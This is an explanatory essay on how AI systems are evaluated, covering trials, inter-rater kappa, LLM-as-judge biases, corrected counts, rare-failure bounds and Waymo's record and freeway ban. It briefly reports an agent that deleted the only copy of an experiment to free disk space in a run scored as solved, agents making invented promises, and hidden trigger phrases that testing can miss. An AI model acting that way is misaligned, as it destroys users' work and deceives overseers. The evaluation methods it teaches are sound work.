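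Asking how the developers had dated the onset of sepsis would have been the easiest way to expose the flaw in Epic's original test. Anyone who knew that they had used the moment a doctor acted could have predicted trouble without examining any patients. The researchers could not have learned how people talk to a chatbot by asking a similar question, so they needed participants.

### What a trial in use costs

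Payments to the 1,298 participants in the chatbot trial totalled only about £2,900, though the researchers also needed seven doctors to prepare the scenarios and answers, software to run the conversations, and ethical approval. The delay was a bigger problem than the expense. They finished collecting data in October 2024, but the paper came out in 2026, when newer models were available. Similarly, version 2 of the sepsis model had been on the market for more than three years before Wong, Currey and colleagues published their results, and 731 hospitals were already using it by August 2025.

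A trial can also expose people to harm from a system that doesn't work. The Boston hospitals avoided this by hiding the alerts from staff while the model ran on current patients. A silent trial like this can show whether the data differ from the test data, but not how doctors respond to an alert.

The size of trial needed depends on the outcome. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the four health systems died in hospital. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that death rate from 10% to 8% would need about 6,400 sepsis patients, or nearly 200,000 hospital visits at the sepsis rate in that study. A much smaller trial can reveal a gap as wide as the chatbots'. With 50 responses and a success rate of 34%, the confidence interval would run from 21% to 47%, far below the 95% that the models achieved alone. At £2.25 a person, that pilot would cost a developer little more than £100.

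## How far can human and automated readers be trusted?

Reading is usually cheaper than running a trial, and it can explain a result that a trial only measures. Bean, Payne and colleagues had to read 30 conversations to learn why chatbots had helped people so little. But reading is evidence only if the reader's judgements are accurate enough for the claim. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent can delete a customer's data, but to claim that it does so in 2% of runs, an evaluator needs a reader whose error rate is either known or well below 2%.

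### Agreement between two readers

The usual check is to have two people label the same cases separately. Suppose they read 100 customer-service conversations and mark whether the agent gave in to pressure.

| | B: gave in | B: held firm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gave in | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A: held firm | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| All | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the conversations, but most of those are cases where nothing happened. Two people who labelled at random, at the same rates as A and B, would agree on 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88, or 80.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got beyond that:

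κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.900 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.49. This fits the table, where the readers agreed on only 6 of the 16 conversations that at least one of them flagged. The version of kappa in the review of 445 benchmarks sets chance agreement at 50% for any yes-or-no question and would give 0.80, so a report should state which version it uses.

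Raw agreement and kappa can also differ because they are calculated from different sets of comparisons. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and found that raw agreement with people on one benchmark exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. They attribute the gap to chance, but their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. With three equally likely labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, far above the 0.51 or less that they report. Their results are easier to interpret on a benchmark without ties, where the best judge had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90.

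### Readers can agree and be wrong

High agreement shows that readers apply a rule in the same way. But if two readers misunderstand an airline's refund policy in the same way, they can have a kappa of 1 (perfect agreement) and still mislabel every refund.

Automated readers share errors too. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 logs of agents operating phones, then tested five existing judging methods with each of two language models. In 22 logs, at least four of the five methods were wrong with both models. In 17 of these, the judges accepted a failed task as a success. The researchers suspect these cases are ambiguous, but a majority vote among the judges would get them wrong either way.

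Voting also did little to improve agreement with humans in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests models as judges of replies to users with signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single model.

A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be badly biased. Norman and colleagues showed each judge pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first-placed answer half the time. The rate for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, differed from 50% by 19 percentage points, although its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (a reliability of 0.992).

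### How well language models judge

Evaluators use language models as judges because human labelling is slow. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the steps of agents that operated computers. The best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through the same 305 tasks for about $250. The table compares judges with people in this study, the phone study, and *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), where experts assessed suggested design improvements. F1, the score that WILDS used for naming animals, is averaged here over the "yes" and "no" labels.

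| Judgement | Measure | Best judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the phone agent complete its task? | Agreement | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| Did the computer agent reach the subgoal? | Agreement | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Did this step make progress? | F1 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal feasible at all? | F1 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Is the design suggestion good? | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.72 |

In the first row, 88.4% is how often the two annotators agreed with each other, and 90.9% is how often the judge agreed with the label they settled on after discussing their disagreements. Both annotators can err, so the judge's higher figure does not mean that it was more accurate than they were. If their errors were independent, each annotator would have been right about 94% of the time.

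Language-model judges did well when the question had a definite answer and poorly when it called for interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol called a subgoal infeasible in 5% of its judgements, compared with 15% for people. By contrast, *SecRespond* (2026) reports excellent agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.94) between language models and a security expert who graded agents' responses to cyberattacks with the same detailed rubric, though the comparison included only one expert.

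An LLM judge's agreement with experts also depends on whether it has to match one expert or most of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time. One judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%.

### Order, length and a judge's own answers

Order bias varies widely between models. In Norman and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points. A simple remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. Preference for longer answers was a serious problem in 2023. Norman and colleagues found almost none in any of the 21 judges, but they used only one set of instructions.

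The evidence on whether judges favour their own answers is mixed. In one experiment in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did, and the bias was slightly stronger when the authors' names were hidden. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias persists even with detailed rubrics, and that it grew with answer length on two benchmarks. *SecRespond*, however, found little favouritism towards a judge's own model family.

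Some of a judge's apparent favouritism for its own answers is ordinary confusion. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance. The models were mostly old and small, so current judges may differ. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by choosing a judge from a model family not in the comparison.

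### Where judges fail

Long logs are a bigger problem than favouritism. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in agents' runs, and the annotators agreed on its location with a kappa of 0.73. The best of six leading models found the exact step in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed command-line runs, though GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half of the failed runs.

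The judges were also poor at telling failed runs from sound ones, which should be an easier task. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs but wrongly flagged 55% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound runs. The best F1 score for detecting failures was 70%, compared with 68% for a program that flags every run.

A judge's hit rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct customer-service runs, so each faulty run had a correct version to compare it with. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four types of fault that did not change the reply. It flagged the correct versions equally often, so its flags did not depend on the faults. When the same model read the whole log and had to check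 each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs, but it still missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi had added to replies.

A judge may also notice a fault that the rest of the system doesn't act on. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic quality check failed none of them. The judge had often described such problems in its notes. Its scoring form had no category for a mishandled order, so it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice", and the quality check didn't use the judge's scores. Adding the missing category and using the scores in the quality check would have helped this company more than a better judge.

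### Correcting a count

An evaluator can use an imperfect judge to count cases if people check a random sample of its decisions. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 logs and flags 80 for some behaviour. People check 40 of the flagged logs and confirm 30. They also check 100 of the 920 unflagged logs and find the behaviour in 2.

flagged: 80 × 30/40 = 60

unflagged: 920 × 2/100 = 18.4

The estimate is about 78 cases, close to the 80 that the judge flagged, but only because the judge's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. The judge found 60 of the 78, or about 77%.

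The estimate for the unflagged logs is the least certain because it rests on only two cases. The 95% interval around 2 in 100 is about 0.2% to 7%, so the judge may have missed anywhere from 2 to 65 cases. Even if the flagged logs contain exactly 60 true cases, the total could be anywhere from 62 to 125, and the judge could have caught as many as 97% of them or as few as 48%. The range for the flagged logs is much narrower, roughly 52 to 68 true cases. Further checking should therefore go to the unflagged logs. If people checked 400 of them and found 8 cases, the range for missed cases would narrow to about 8 to 36.

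If the judge's error rates are already known, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that needs only the share of logs flagged:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the judge flags (0.765 here), and specificity is the share of other logs it leaves unflagged (0.978). If the judge flags 120 of the next 1,000 logs, the estimated number of real cases is about 132. This assumes that the judge's error rates have not changed, which is doubtful after an update to the agent or the judge. The error rates are also estimates, so *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, includes their uncertainty in its intervals.

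False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers content that makes up 0.1% of the total. If a judge catches 90% of that content and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags will be wrong. The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, as happened with the quality check for the ordering agent, because the count is zero whether there are no defects or the check misses them all.

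### Explanations of single predictions

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's prediction. A radiologist might use one to check that a pneumonia model relied on the lungs and not on a label in the corner. But a map can look sensible without reflecting what the model does.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed everything it had learned. A faithful map should then change completely, though such a change doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Maps from some methods, including simple gradients and Grad-CAM, did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

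In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later asked whether explanations help people find spurious correlations. They trained models to rely on signals planted in the images. The explanations they tested didn't help users who didn't already know what to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to a spurious signal that the model did not use. A map is therefore best treated as a source of guesses to check with a contrastive test.

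### Anecdotes and how much to read

Someone with 10,000 logs from one agent can find three brilliant ones and three terrible ones. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space, in a run that the benchmark scored as solved. The example proves that this can happen, but readers also need to know that the audit flagged 65 unsafe actions in about 2,500 runs. Anyone who publishes examples should say how many logs they read and how they chose the examples, and include a few picked at random.

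Qualitative researchers often stop reading when new kinds of failure stop appearing. A rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how close that point is:

chance that the next case is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / cases read

If a reader has sorted 100 errors into 12 kinds, and four of those kinds contain only one error each, about one in 25 further errors will be of a new kind. This estimate assumes that the cases are a random sample from an unchanging system, but systems often change. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers found nine recurring problems in the first 31 conversations and seven more when they extended the batch to 100. After the company made repairs, they reviewed another 160 conversations and found 14 more problems, some of them old faults that had returned. A team should therefore start reading again after every substantial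 change.

The stopping point also depends on how finely the reader divides mistakes into kinds. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, two language models sorted agents' mistakes, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for ten broad families but only 0.30 for the detailed categories. When agreement is that low, a reader may count a mistake as a new kind when it belongs to an existing one.

### Does a model as judge only move the problem?

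Critics of automated log reading object that if an agent can't be trusted without evaluation, neither can the model that judges its logs, nor whatever evaluates that judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply, without offering data, that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can be an unreliable agent and still a competent judge.

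The available data support the reply only for narrow questions. Mohammadi's judge was nearly perfect when it checked each step against a written procedure, though the faults were artificial and the task was simple. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on human-labelled logs and used it to choose among several attempts by much larger agents. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of command-line tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software problems.

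Judging whether a run went wrong can be harder than doing the task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified as an agent, but when it judged other software runs, it classified only about 57% correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. The two sets of problems differ, and an agent can run the code, while the judge only read about it. Being unable to run the code probably explains much of the judge's poor result, which suggests letting judges run tests too.

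The OSWorld-Pro results don't show that judging subgoals was easier than completing them. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly and completed 93.1% of the feasible ones. It finished only 74.8% of tasks, but a task has about nine subgoals, so that figure isn't comparable with its accuracy in judging single subgoals.

The regress stops when people check a random sample. Correcting the count of 1,000 logs took 140 human judgements, and the same method would work with a much worse judge, though the estimate would be less precise. The method requires those 140 labels to be right, so a second person should label some of the logs independently, and someone who knows the task well should settle disagreements.

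## How far can testing rule out rare failures?

Even someone who reads logs perfectly can only find failures that have already happened. If an agent deletes a customer's data once in 10,000 runs, the first 1,000 logs will probably not include a case. Testers who have seen no failures therefore need to know how high the failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a bound with 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

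(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above 1% with about 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. A rate of 0.5% is still quite possible, since a system with that rate has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

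The maintenance assistant in the engineering example wrongly closed a work order once in 20,000 requests. To show that a new version is no worse, its developers would need about 60,000 requests without a failure, or about 95,000 with one failure. If the new version's true failure rate were exactly one in 20,000, it would get through 60,000 requests without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would have to be much better, with a true rate of about one in 570,000.

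The rule assumes that someone notices every failure. If the reader catches only 77% of them, 300 apparently clean runs give a bound of 1.3%.

### Dependent trials and changed conditions

Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of 30 tasks with ten attempts each. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the tester really has 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. For cases in between, a common approximation divides the number of runs by

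1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With ten attempts and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 runs are worth about 107, and the bound is 2.8%. A clean record gives the tester no way to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. The tester has to take it from earlier versions that did fail, or assume the worst.

A change in conditions can weaken the bound even more. Suppose only six of the 300 runs involved a refund, and all six succeeded. Those six runs rule out only refund failure rates above 39%. If refunds make up 20% of requests in actual use, the overall failure rate could be as high as 8%. If the test included no refunds, it puts no upper bound on the refund failure rate.

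### Rates too low to test

Critical systems on civil airliners must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from any given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free testing would justify belief in such a rate. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

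t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the assessor needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

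Repairing faults as they appear doesn't rule out rare failures, because common faults tend to appear first and each later repair improves the system less. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

### Can other evidence fill the gap?

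These arguments concern testing alone, but an assessor usually knows more about a system than its test results. The developer's past record can add confidence. If a company's last n products all met the requirement and the assessor had no earlier opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new kind of AI system.

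Redundancy looks more promising. In an example from Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, three teams each write a version of a program, and the system follows the majority. Each version fails once in a million executions, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together at some point in an hour is

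3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

But if all three always failed on the same inputs, the chance would be 0.0036, more than 300,000 times higher. Separate teams do make some of the same mistakes, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. To show by testing that joint failures are rare enough, the developers would need about as many trials as they would need to test the whole system.

A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. For example, a proof that a car brakes whenever its software detects a worker doesn't show that the software will detect one.

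Fast simulation helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that handles ten inputs a second in real time would need 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a day would need only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are themselves correct.

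They also say that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, since what an assessor can show depends on the system. For example, good development practice may be evidence that a program has no dangerous faults. An assessor who is 99% sure that a short reactor-shutdown program has none can put the chance that such a fault ever causes a failure at 1% or less, however long the program runs. This argument doesn't work for a large language model, because its developers already know that it makes mistakes.

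For complex AI systems, the most practical response is to avoid needing such a low failure rate. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not accept claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so plants needed other safety mechanisms. The separate program that blocks an agent's unapproved actions serves the same purpose and can be simple enough to check thoroughly.

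### How many miles a driverless car needs

Deaths are rare per mile with human drivers, at 1.09 per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat that rate. The table gives their results for 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement.

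| What the test should show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| An improvement, if the true rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

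### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, most of them after the service opened to the public. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
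|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for the three most serious crashes, a 95% interval runs from about one to nine, far below 58.

The comparison depends more on how Waymo estimated the human rate. It used a method its researchers had published in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*). The method starts from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

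Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction the reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons have no such correction, which probably biases them somewhat against Waymo.

The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo also couldn't adjust for the time of day, and it pooled many versions of its software. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles up to 2024, although Waymo's rate was higher than the human one in Austin. Waymo's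 own later figures show fewer injury crashes than human drivers, including in Austin, but they cover a different outcome and many more miles.

All this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary city streets. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's easiest test. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths and gives no separate figure for them.

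One could instead infer the risk of death from less serious crashes. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will still stop many of them from becoming fatal. On this argument, the large fall in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, provided that driverless cars' crashes are about as likely to kill as human drivers' crashes of the same severity. That might not hold if driverless cars fail in new ways, such as driving at speed towards road workers.

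### A closed freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US 101, a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city that had them, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

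Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May over similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars returned to freeways in July, Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports, and the November incidents happened despite the repairs.

The injury figures could not have revealed this problem, because they compare crashes on surface streets, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything is not counted. Even an average over freeway trips would give closures very little weight. For example, if a fleet makes a million freeway trips, 200 of them reach an active closure, and the cars wrongly enter it 20 times, then the cars behave correctly on 99.998% of trips but at only 90% of closures.

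A repair is also hard to verify on the road. To show that the repair has brought the failure rate at closures below 1%, the company needs about 300 closures without a failure. At one closure per 5,000 trips, that would take about 1.5 million trips.

The ban concerns a particular weakness and doesn't contradict Waymo's record on city streets. California asked for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Kalra and Paddock had expected uncertainty to remain however much testing was done before release, and recommended pilot programmes with rules that change as evidence arrives. Here the rules changed before anyone was hurt, but only after the same failure had happened repeatedly.

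### Testing rare scenes on purpose

Testers don't have to wait for a closure, because they can build one on a test track or in a simulator. A scenario catalogue is a list of such scenes, each of which the system meets many times. If the testers know how common each scene is, they can combine the results:

failure rate = Σ P(scene) × P(failure in that scene)

Waymo did something similar with fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This provides useful evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for the software to cause or fail to avoid one. But the list contains only crashes that people have had, so it can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a computer would make. The method assumes that the list is nearly complete and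 that the system behaves in a staged scene as it would in a real one.

Importance sampling makes a simulation concentrate on dangerous conditions and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be how often condition x occurs in reality and q(x) how often the tester simulates it. With n simulated trips, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ 1[failure on trip i] × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose one freeway trip in 1,000 meets a closure, and the car fails at 2% of closures. The true rate from this cause is one failure in 50,000 trips, so 10,000 ordinary simulated trips would probably contain none. The tester instead puts a closure in half of the 10,000 trips and sees 100 failures. Each gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, because closures are 500 times as common in the simulation as on the road:

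100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

This is one in 50,000, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need five million trips for the same precision.

But the small error can mislead because it covers only the failures that the tester thought to make common. The other 5,000 trips had no closures and no failures. By the rule of three, they rule out only failure rates above 0.06% on such trips, which is 30 times the estimated rate from closures. The method also assumes that the simulator is realistic and that the tester knows how common closures are. If one trip in 200 actually meets a closure, the true rate is five times the estimate.

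### Extrapolating from a language model's worst answers

A tester can learn about a language model's rare outputs even when none has appeared. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the tester can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer to each prompt. Most of these probabilities will be tiny, but the highest may rise in a regular way as the tester adds prompts.

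Suppose the highest probability of the harmful answer for any single prompt is one in ten million among 100 prompts, one in a million among 1,000 and one in 100,000 among 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts has raised it tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of ten million prompts will produce the harmful answer about once in 100 attempts. A tester who read only one answer to each of the 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

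Small errors in the trend matter a lot over such a distance. If each further tenfold increase raised the highest probability only fivefold, the worst prompt would produce the harmful answer once in 800 attempts. The tester also has to specify the harmful answer in advance and draw the test prompts from the same source as those in actual use. Users who deliberately search for a weakness will find worse prompts sooner than the trend predicts. The method can also miss a secret phrase that makes the model misbehave, because the probabilities for ordinary prompts may show no sign of it.
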